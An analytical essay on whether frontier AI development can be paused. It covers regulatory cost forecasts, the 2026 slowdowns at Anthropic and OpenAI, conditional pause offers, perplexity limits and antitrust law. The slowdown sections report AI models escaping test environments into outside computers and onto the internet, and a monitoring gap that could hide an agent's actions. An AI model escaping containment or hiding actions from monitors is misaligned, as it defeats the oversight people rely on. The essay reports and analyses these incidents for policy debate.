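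Invention explains many of the real overestimates. Officials once expected a limit on a toxic chemical in beef to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers changed their practices and had to destroy only three. Costs fell most reliably under rules that used permits or fees and let companies choose how to comply. Invention takes time, and Harrington and colleagues suggest that industry protests sometimes provide it by delaying a rule. Engineers use the delay to find a cheaper method, and the original forecast then looks too high, though it might have been about right if the rule had started at once. Chemists found many of the CFC substitutes while officials were still negotiating.

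Even the finding that regulators overestimate costs is disputed. In *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, Simpson (2011) reviewed ten surveys, and in every one most forecasts were too high. He showed that unbiased forecasts could produce this result. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, and the regulator correctly forecasts the average, 100. The forecast will be twice the actual cost half the time and two thirds of it the other half, so the average ratio of forecast to actual cost will be a third too high. A few rules can also cost far more than the rest, in which case an unbiased forecast of the average will be too high for most rules and much too low for those few.

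Simpson tested cost forecasts for 18 rules that had usable figures and could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were right on average. Individual forecasts were often far off, ranging from about a fifth of the actual cost to eleven times it. He also describes a 2005 White House review whose results were more balanced than most, with 16 forecasts too high, 12 too low and 12 about right. Cato Institute's *Presume Much* reports a later set of reviews in which regulators also overestimated some benefits and underestimated others.

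Industry's forecasts of what rules will cost have a worse record than regulators'. An early study for the EPA, which Simpson also describes, found that industry overestimated capital costs for four of five rules and the EPA did so for three. That is a small difference in a tiny sample, but later work on vehicle rules also found the EPA's estimates more accurate than the companies'.

### What this can show about AI developers

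The industrial record is a good reason to discount an AI company's prediction that a safety rule would ruin it. It bears less directly on the claim that frontier development cannot be halted. The carmakers and PVC manufacturers said they couldn't solve an engineering problem, then solved it once a law made them try. AI developers are instead claiming that others would continue if they stopped. Foreign carmakers had to meet the American limits to sell cars in America, so GM didn't lose its market to dirtier rivals, but a Chinese company can train a model in China without American permission. The earlier rules also left companies free to improve their products, while a halt would prevent AI developers from doing so.

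The comparison with past industries is closest for verification, where the obstacle is largely engineering. Those industries underestimated what engineers could do under pressure. DuPont's decision to suspend work on CFC alternatives shows the risk of letting a company control the research that would make restricting it feasible. If the company doesn't look for ways to comply, it can make a restriction infeasible for years and honestly report that no way to comply exists.

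Cost forecasts for verification could still be too low. Harrington and his colleagues point out that governments usually underestimate the cost of things they build, such as railways and weapons, and of rules that involve public investment. A network of inspectors and monitored data centres would be closer to a public investment, such as a sewage system, than to a limit on exhaust fumes. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) also notes that many regulations can be relaxed if costs turn out much higher than expected. Ruckelshaus could give carmakers another year without much harm, but a halt on AI might fail if even one developer got an extension.

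An industry's claim that a restriction is impossible is weak evidence that it is, but the claim isn't evidence that the restriction is possible. Suppose companies call a restriction impossible every time it is, and 90% of the time when it isn't. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance of impossibility should raise that to about 22% after hearing the claim. With so small a change, the question has to be decided on other evidence.

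The choice of cases distorts both records. Grace and Maas looked for cases of restraint, so their lists have no matching count of the technologies that people tried and failed to stop. Maas may be right that many successes have left no trace, but secret violations also leave none, and they look like successes until someone exposes them. Collections of false alarms miss the cases where an industry convinced lawmakers to drop a rule as impossible, since, as Simpson notes in passing, nobody can check forecasts for rules that were never issued. A fairer survey than any of these would start with every restriction that an industry called impossible in a given period, including the ones lawmakers dropped, and have independent engineers judge each claim.

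## What happened when developers slowed down on their own

Past restrictions mostly applied to whole industries at once, so they provide little evidence about what happens when only one company stops. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each slowed down more than once without waiting for anyone else, and their rivals' behavior during those slowdowns provides some evidence about the replacement argument.

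If the leading developer stops and its rivals continue as planned, the next advance is delayed until the nearest rival reaches it. Stopping makes no difference only if a rival was already equally close to that advance, or if rivals speed up enough to reach it just as soon as the leader would have.

Suppose the leader delays a new capability and its nearest rival keeps to its plans. The world then gains either the length of the delay or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter:

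| Leader's lead | Gain from a six-week delay | Gain from a four-month delay | Gain from an indefinite halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| 3 months | 6 weeks | 3 months | 3 months |
| 9 months | 6 weeks | 4 months | 9 months |

The three-month row matches Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The nine-month row matches the middle of his range for the American lead over Chinese models, and it would apply only if every American company stopped.

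Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 fits this arithmetic fairly well. NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT* reports a podcast interview in which Amodei said that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". The gain was about as long as Anthropic's three-month lead over ChatGPT. After ChatGPT came out, Anthropic lost customers by holding Claude back until March 2023, and the extra wait gained no one more time.

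### The slowdowns of 2026

| Slowdown | What stopped | How long | Stated reason | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos | Public release of a finished model | February to June | Attackers could use it to break into common software | Use by staff and, from April, about fifty organisations |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Better security after the Hugging Face attack | Preparations to release GPT-6 Astra |
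| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet | Sales of existing models |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Permanently, though a successor came out on 17 November | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Work on the successor |
| Anthropic, next model | The start of pretraining | At least six weeks, from November to January | Protecting the weights and improving alignment | Smaller-scale research and some releases |

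(Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for doing tasks well.)

Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning after four of its models got out of a test environment and into other organisations' computers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

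Only Anthropic's pretraining delay held up the start of a new frontier model. OpenAI's pauses interrupted later stages of training. The companies withheld Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra from the public after the models were finished, which by itself did not stop them from training the next ones.

### The model that Anthropic kept to itself

Mythos came to public attention in late March, when a misconfigured publishing system exposed Anthropic's internal documents about it. According to *The Zero-Day Monster*, in the newsletter AI Central, Anthropic then gave access to twelve partners, including its rival Google, and to roughly forty other groups responsible for critical software. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and Anthropic wanted the software's owners to fix them before attackers had a similar tool.

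The public could not have known about the first weeks of this delay because it hadn't yet heard of the model. The February date comes from Amodei, who wrote on X in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The danger itself was easier to check. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz said he was taking Anthropic's word about the danger, but he argued that a false claim would soon have been exposed. Anthropic had demonstrated some of the flaws in public, and the biggest technology and security companies were cooperating.

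Anthropic may have had other reasons to wait. A Bloomberg article, published in Ukrainian by iPress.ua as *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, noted that Mythos was expensive to run at a time when Anthropic could barely meet demand for its existing products. Keeping it private also made it harder for Chinese companies to train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. These motives don't make the security concern insincere, but they mean Anthropic may have given up less by waiting than it seems.

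OpenAI does not appear to have rushed a rival product to the public in response. According to the same article, it was finishing a model with broader cybersecurity abilities, which it also planned to give only to selected partners. It had already begun a pilot programme to give such tools to defenders first, so it was not simply copying Anthropic.

Commentators disagree about how much of a lead Anthropic gave up. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz reports that the writer Ramez Naam compared models on an index combining many benchmarks and calculated that Mythos was only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the calculation meant anything, and Mowshowitz thought the index had always understated Claude's abilities. If Naam is right, a four-month delay was longer than the lead. Mythos may still have been much further ahead at finding and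 exploiting security flaws, the ability that worried Anthropic.

Anthropic's staff were using Mythos throughout the delay, according to Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem*. The delay was a real safeguard against hackers, but it offers little reassurance to anyone worried that AI will speed up the building of more AI, since the people doing that building already had the model.

### OpenAI's eleven days

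After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was ready to slow down again if it could not guarantee enough control over its models. The Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт reported this in early September in *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, when the two-week August pause was over and GPT-6 Astra was going on sale.

OpenAI paused again within weeks, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. While training was stopped, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement saying that the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and restarted training on 1 October.

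So 11 days was enough to find and fix serious problems, which counts against the idea that short pauses are only for show. But most of the evidence for the repairs comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI, had separately found several holes in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every hole that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood had not verified this, and OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

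According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI did release a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and it presented its next flagship in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Customers therefore waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new Astra than OpenAI had intended, depending on when in October the shelved model was due.

GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has sold with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Less than two months after shelving one model as insufficiently controllable, OpenAI was selling another that it considered better at advancing the frontier. The new model may well be easier to control, but the postponement was short and frontier development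 continued.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

When Amodei first called for pacing in September, Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that his plan committed Anthropic only to letting outside evaluators in, and that any real slowdown depended on others. But in the prospectus it published on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month, to protect its weights against theft. This postponed the start of a training run, although Hindustan Times described it as a pause in training, which suggests that Anthropic interrupted a run already under way.

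In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz took the same prospectus to suggest that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own. Yet the company had just done so on a small scale.

Amodei announced what was almost certainly the same delay on 30 November, and gave better alignment as a further reason. Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and suspended the general release of new ones, according to UNN (2026). The internal delay may matter more, because it keeps staff from using the model to build its successor.

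Mynavi News (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from teams that train and run models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. If the total is about 150 people, that is roughly 3% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, and that Amodei acknowledged in his notes that this research would make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay.

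The 14-day wait before researchers can use a new model to help build its successors is a trial, and it exempts safety and security research. Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so they lose only two weeks of the new model's improvements. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

These measures look small next to METR's estimate that the pace of improvement had doubled (range 1.3 to 3 times). At twice last year's pace, a company that lost six full weeks of work would still make nearly 1.8 times last year's progress, and Anthropic lost less than that. This is one reason to take seriously Lifland's estimate that the delay gained only two to three days.

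### Did anyone speed up?

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile piece on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, quotes a reaction to Amodei's essay that contrasts his call for restraint with Google's apparent progress towards recursive self-improvement. This appears to match the replacement argument's prediction.

Google would almost certainly have released these four models even if Anthropic had not delayed, though. The first came out before Anthropic disclosed its delay. The last, Gemini 4 Neon, came out 23 days after the disclosure, and developing a frontier model from scratch takes months.

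Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI paused training. Building a frontier model takes much longer than that, so Anthropic can't have developed it in response to the pause.

A rival that wanted to exploit a pause would start its next training run earlier, hire the other company's staff or buy more chips, and outsiders would see little of this for months. So by early December it was too soon to say whether anyone had sped up because Anthropic slowed down. Rivals visibly carried on, which supports the claim that they won't stop just because one company does, but not the further claim that the company's stopping changed nothing.

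How long a developer can slow down before rivals catch up depends partly on the size of its lead. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 62 points on its general index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The article puts the previous Astra at about 57, so OpenAI's flagship had gained about five points in about 11 weeks. At that rate, Anthropic was six or seven weeks ahead of OpenAI and about 11 weeks ahead of Google.

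This conversion is crude because it rests on a single interval and models improve in jumps. The models' ranking also depends on the test. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work that OpenAI chose to publicise, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points more than Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost. Anthropic's lead in November was probably between nothing and a couple of months, so its six-week delay could have gained the world anywhere from no time to six weeks.

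### What slowing down cost

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that training delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. In November, Amodei wrote in stronger terms of "costly delays", Scripps News reports. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei said the company had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points.

That cost is hard to find in the accounts. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Mowshowitz gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. Those figures imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so revenue more than doubled while most customers couldn't buy Mythos. Revenue might have grown even faster if Anthropic had sold Mythos more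 widely, but it couldn't have served many more buyers if Bloomberg was right about the shortage of computing power.

Growth slowed in the third quarter, and Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI. Mowshowitz mentions customers' dislike of several Opus models, Fable's data retention problems, and the strength of GPT-6 Astra. None of these is a deliberate slowdown. OpenAI might have been further behind if Anthropic had sold Mythos from February, but nobody has shown this. The pretraining delay began after the quarter ended.

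The stock market seemed to welcome the delay. On the day Amodei announced it, shares in Anthropic, which had been trading for only 11 days after a record offering, rose 15.9% to $106.45. That added about $260 billion to the company's value. But several other things could have moved the price:

- Index funds had to buy. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* had reported ten days earlier. The shares were up about 7% in the morning, so more than half of the rise came later, when funds would have been preparing to buy at the close.
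- The essay contained commercial good news. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and that Claude had sped this up. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day as investors took notice.
- The price was already swinging wildly. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) records a low of $73.85 on 25 November, so the shares had recovered by 24% before the essay appeared. On 3 December they closed at $121.04.

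Forced buying doesn't guarantee that a stock will rise, particularly when traders know about it in advance. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). So the index purchases may explain less than the critics think.

The share price was too noisy to measure the cost of the delay. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic took in just under $8 billion in revenue every six weeks. Even losing all of that would have cost investors only about half of one percent of the company's value, too little to detect on a day when the shares moved by 16%. The rise is reasonable evidence that investors didn't expect the delay to do serious damage, but it doesn't show that they approved of slowing down.

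### A delay that outsiders cannot see

The software engineer who writes the newsletter Tech Trenches, a critic of Anthropic, asks how anyone outside the company would know that the delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original date in November and will not see when pretraining starts. Satellite images can't show whether a data centre's chips are training a new model or serving customers.

Tech Trenches believes that the start date did move, because a company that makes a false statement in a prospectus risks legal trouble. This makes the prospectus better evidence than Amodei's essay. Anthropic listed the delay among its risk factors and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic presented the same fact to investors as a risk and then to everyone else as a sign of its leadership in safety. That's true, but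 the two accounts are compatible, and a company inventing a delay to win praise would hardly have first announced it as a risk.

The run might have been delayed anyway, since large projects run late for ordinary reasons, and only Anthropic knows whether this one would have. For example, Anthropic may have been waiting for more computing capacity. It said in its prospectus that it expected the last of the capacity it is renting from SpaceX's AI business to arrive in December, and a run that starts in January could use it. Nobody has produced evidence that this is why the date moved, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

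The 14-day wait has the same weakness. Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay does not mention anyone checking the 14 days or publishing a log of how staff used the new model.

An evaluator inside the company could fix most of this. Anthropic would have to give the evaluator its planned start date before deciding on a delay, and the evaluator would confirm whether the run started late and why. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so the arrangement is practical. But Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

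### From six weeks to a halt

The slowdowns of 2026 refute the most literal version of "we can't stop". OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days, Anthropic put off its next big project for at least six weeks, and neither suffered visible harm. We can't estimate the harm from a halt of several years by scaling up those results, because harm probably doesn't grow in proportion to a halt's length. Anthropic could wait safely while it was selling the model with the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index. Once rivals pass a company that has stopped, it loses more customers every month and still has to pay many of its bills. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month for the SpaceX capacity alone, though it could use those chips to run existing models.

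The companies also had selfish reasons for most of these slowdowns. Anthropic would be the main victim if someone stole its weights, and OpenAI had to deal with the consequences when its agents attacked other organisations. The slowdowns therefore don't show that a company would stop for everyone else's benefit. Mythos comes closest to showing this, because hackers using it would have hurt the whole internet, but Anthropic would have got much of the blame.

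A longer halt might also gain more time than the length of the leader's lead, because followers learn from leaders. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fake accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to AI Central. If companies like these depend on copying the latest American models, they would slow down when there were no new ones to copy. A six-week delay is too short to show how strong this effect is, or whether rivals would poach staff and customers from a company that had stopped for good.

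A proper test would require the leading developer to stop for longer than its lead over rivals, probably at least six months. Evaluators would also have to record the planned training and release dates of the leader and its rivals beforehand. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a rival had sped up or simply kept to its schedule.

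## Offers to stop or slow if others do

A developer that would like to stop but fears its rivals can make a conditional commitment, a promise to stop or slow if named others do the same. If competition is the only thing keeping the developer going, it loses little by making this promise, because it can continue if the others refuse and gets the joint halt it said it wanted if they accept.

In the earlier game theory example, both developers do better if both halt than if they race. This is true even in the prisoner's dilemma, where each would be tempted to cheat. A developer in that position should want the promise to be binding, because the same terms would restrain a rival it doesn't trust.

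A developer has a reason to refuse a verified halt covering all its rivals only if it would rather see everyone race than everyone stop, perhaps because it thinks the benefits of AI are worth the risk. Refusal is therefore quite informative, since the developer can't cite competition from those rivals as its reason for continuing. Acceptance is less informative, because a developer that expects a rival to refuse can agree without expecting to have to stop.

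If two developers each promise "I will stop if you stop", both can keep going indefinitely without breaking their word, because neither has to stop first. A usable promise needs a date or event at which everyone stops together, and someone to declare when it has arrived. Crowdfunding sites solve a similar problem by charging nobody until enough people have pledged.

### The record since 2018

| Offer or request | Trigger | Who judges | Met so far? |
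|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A safety-minded rival that shares its values comes close to AGI first | OpenAI | OpenAI has never said so |
| Open letter, March 2023 | All labs agree to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Unspecified | No |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 | Its models outgrow its safeguards | Anthropic | No pause announced |
| The same policy, February 2026 | As before, but only with a significant lead over competitors | Anthropic | No pause announced |
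| Hassabis, January 2026 | Every other company and country pauses | Unspecified | No |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Other developers at or near the frontier verifiably slow or pause | Unspecified | No |

OpenAI's Charter promised that the company would stop competing with a rival that shared its values and was closer to building AGI, and would start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. On some estimates that moment may be close. Amodei thought in January 2026 that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, and in November Anthropic was slightly ahead of OpenAI on the Artificial Analysis index. But OpenAI can always say that Anthropic isn't really ahead or doesn't share its values. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the new principles Altman published for the company in 2026 as increasingly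 concerned with the present rather than the future.

The 2023 letter was a request for a pause, and no developer had to promise anything. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised it through the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but were "trapped in this race to the bottom". He said this meant no company could pause alone. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no lab paused, as Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

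Tegmark is reporting private conversations, and he had an interest in finding sympathy for his letter. If he is right, though, each executive passed up an easy chance to announce that their company would pause if the others did. Amodei later gave a different explanation from Tegmark's, saying that the extra time would have been of little use in 2023.

The letter's terms also favored OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, so it would have had to stop at once, while competitors could have kept training until they caught up. This gives a leading developer good reason to dislike a capability ceiling, whether or not anyone could enforce it.

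Anthropic's original policy said the company would pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards, whether or not rivals also stopped. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The condition has some logic, because a leader's halt gains the world no more time than the length of its lead, so a company with no lead gains nothing by stopping. But Anthropic decides what counts as a significant lead. Amodei later said the company had had a lead of several months with Mythos, which it was holding back in the month the new policy took effect. If several months is significant, Anthropic met the condition's requirement about competitors at that time, and whether to pause depended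 on its own view of its safeguards.

Hassabis has come closest to plainly offering to pause if others do. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. He said he thought he would. An interview answer doesn't bind Google, and participation by every country is about the hardest condition anyone could set. Still, his answer suggests that he regards a universal pause as desirable, which Amodei has not said.

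### Anthropic's June offer and Amodei's November objection

Anthropic made its offer in *When AI builds itself*, its June post on recursive self-improvement. If systems existed that let developers check on one another, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. The word "expect" makes this a forecast of Anthropic's own behaviour rather than a promise. The wording also allows Anthropic to slow down without stopping, even if everyone else had stopped.

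Anthropic wrote in the same post that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Its own offer gives a rough trigger but does not specify what would lift the pause or who would adjudicate. It said a meaningful pause would require several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. It thought this possible in principle, citing the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but warned that such regimes had taken decades to build. It wrote that a pause by one lab was "achievable immediately" but would mainly change who was ahead.

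In November Amodei called pausing undesirable, which is hard to reconcile with the June offer. Of his three reasons, only the fear that authoritarian states would build AI first would disappear if those states paused too. Mowshowitz asks him to clarify his position by answering the blogger Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would say no. If so, Amodei would oppose a halt even if rivals joined it, and he could drop them from his argument. If he would say yes, he has good reason to say so publicly, because it would make a coordinated halt more likely.

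### Evaluators and waiting periods

In the autumn the companies moved from general offers to more specific proposals. Under Amodei's first proposal, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators employee-level access to check safety practices and report incidents. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) calls this a credible signal, because Anthropic spends money, gives up confidentiality and lets the evaluators publish bad news. OpenAI made the same commitment, and six companies later signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for outside auditors.

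Evaluators could support a halt by telling rivals whether a company had really stopped, so it matters who pays them and whom they know. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that Open Philanthropy partly funds the evaluator METR, and that an Open Philanthropy co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. It adds that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. None of this shows that an evaluator has distorted its findings, but OpenAI or a Chinese developer would have reason to want evaluators of its own choosing inside Anthropic.

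In November, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that would bind every frontier developer and that an agency could extend. It would be a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day trial. According to UA.News, he compares the wait to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

To estimate roughly what such a wait might do, suppose that the doubled pace METR estimated at Anthropic comes entirely from using the newest models in research, and that the pace keeps doubling every year. A 90-day wait means doing research with models 90 days older, which would slow improvement by 1 − 2^(−90/365), or about 16%. A 60-day wait would slow it by 11%, and the 14-day wait Anthropic has already adopted by less than 3%.

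These effects are small, but they grow if the feedback gets stronger. If the pace of improvement were doubling every three months, a 90-day wait would cut it by half. The comparison with control rods is fair in that respect. But even an endless wait would not halt development, because developers could still use old models to help build new ones.

### Amodei's power to block training

The fifth of Amodei's principles for legislation goes much further. UA.News reports that he said Congress could slow development either by limiting the computing power companies use to raise capabilities or by forbidding them to train or deploy models above certain capability levels without matching safeguards. He prefers the second option, with an agency setting the levels. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* also describes a regulator with the power to block training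 as well as release.

Under the law Amodei is asking Congress to pass, frontier training in the United States would stop if the agency decided that no company's safeguards were good enough for the next level, and it would resume only when some company's were. So when he says that stopping is infeasible, he presumably doesn't mean that the American government couldn't make American companies stop.

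The chance that the power leads to a halt depends on who sets the thresholds and how demanding they are. An agency that accepted each company's own account of its safeguards would rarely block anything. Amodei has left the thresholds to the agency. That is reasonable for a technical standard, but it means people who want a halt and people who want almost no delay could both support his outline.

### Pachocki's limits and perplexity

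Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers agree not to cross certain capability limits until they can understand and monitor their models better. He wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it was not trained on.

A language model reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To calculate perplexity, researchers take the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms over all *N* tokens:

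log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, and lower values are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which is the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measured its models' log-perplexity on internal code that was not in their training data. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the results, which are in the second column below. The other two columns follow from them if OpenAI used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do.

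| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

Pachocki argues that small improvements in prediction have brought large, unforeseen gains in ability. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he doesn't know what will emerge at the next level and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for it.

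A clear advantage of a perplexity limit over a ceiling on computing power is that better algorithms would not help a developer get round it. A METR employee, speaking for himself, made much the same point in a comment Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

The main weakness is that perplexity reflects only pretraining. As Mowshowitz notes, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same on perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length before answering. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would not have prevented that progress.

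Pachocki acknowledges this problem and several others listed in Mint's *Explained*. Developers use different training data and different tests, perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. A binding limit would also give developers a reason to make their models look worse. A developer close to the limit could leave out training data that resembled the test, so that its model scored badly on the test while improving at everything else.

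These limits could halt pretraining if the required improvement in monitoring never came. Pachocki expects that AI may produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027 and doubts that monitoring will keep up, so by his own forecast the limit would restrict pretraining. Developers could still improve existing models through reinforcement learning. Pachocki has not named a number for the first limit. A limit of 0.76 would immediately stop OpenAI's pretraining from advancing, while a limit of 0.68 would allow the next jump first.

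The proposal also does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The Vanguard USA found no sign that any other developer had agreed to the proposal. OpenAI did give up something by publishing its scores, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says companies normally guard as trade secrets.

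### The Altman and Brockman statement

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay. They called for limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. As UA.News describes the plan, a developer would have to show that it had controlled the risks of each tier of capability before entering it. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. OpenAI says it would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control of it.

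A developer that failed the test would have to stay on its tier, so in principle this too could become a halt. But Altman and Brockman did not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that moved up a tier without permission. They also said that a careful company would lose out unless the whole industry agreed on common rules. The statement commits OpenAI to rather little without such an agreement, which would itself raise problems under competition law.

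### What antitrust law forbids

A joint pause by AI developers looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output, and American courts normally condemn such agreements without considering any justification. They do so under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat only a few kinds of agreement this way. They judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing benefits against harms.

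Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Felstead, a researcher on antitrust and AI, thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a pause triggered by dangerous test results, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. But he suspects a company's lawyers would still advise against it, because it could lead to years in court and triple damages.

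The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. A company that decides for itself to stop runs little risk because it has made no agreement, while a formal pact carries the most. An intermediate version, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor and the auditor triggers the pauses, is easier to defend than a formal pact. But the features that make a pause trustworthy, such as notification, verification and penalties, are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement existed.

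Existing antitrust law can give companies some protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research ventures under the rule of reason and can spare them triple damages. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, calls such protection partial. Companies can also describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue, but a favourable answer would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. The department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead says several submissions asked the agencies to protect joint work on AI safety.

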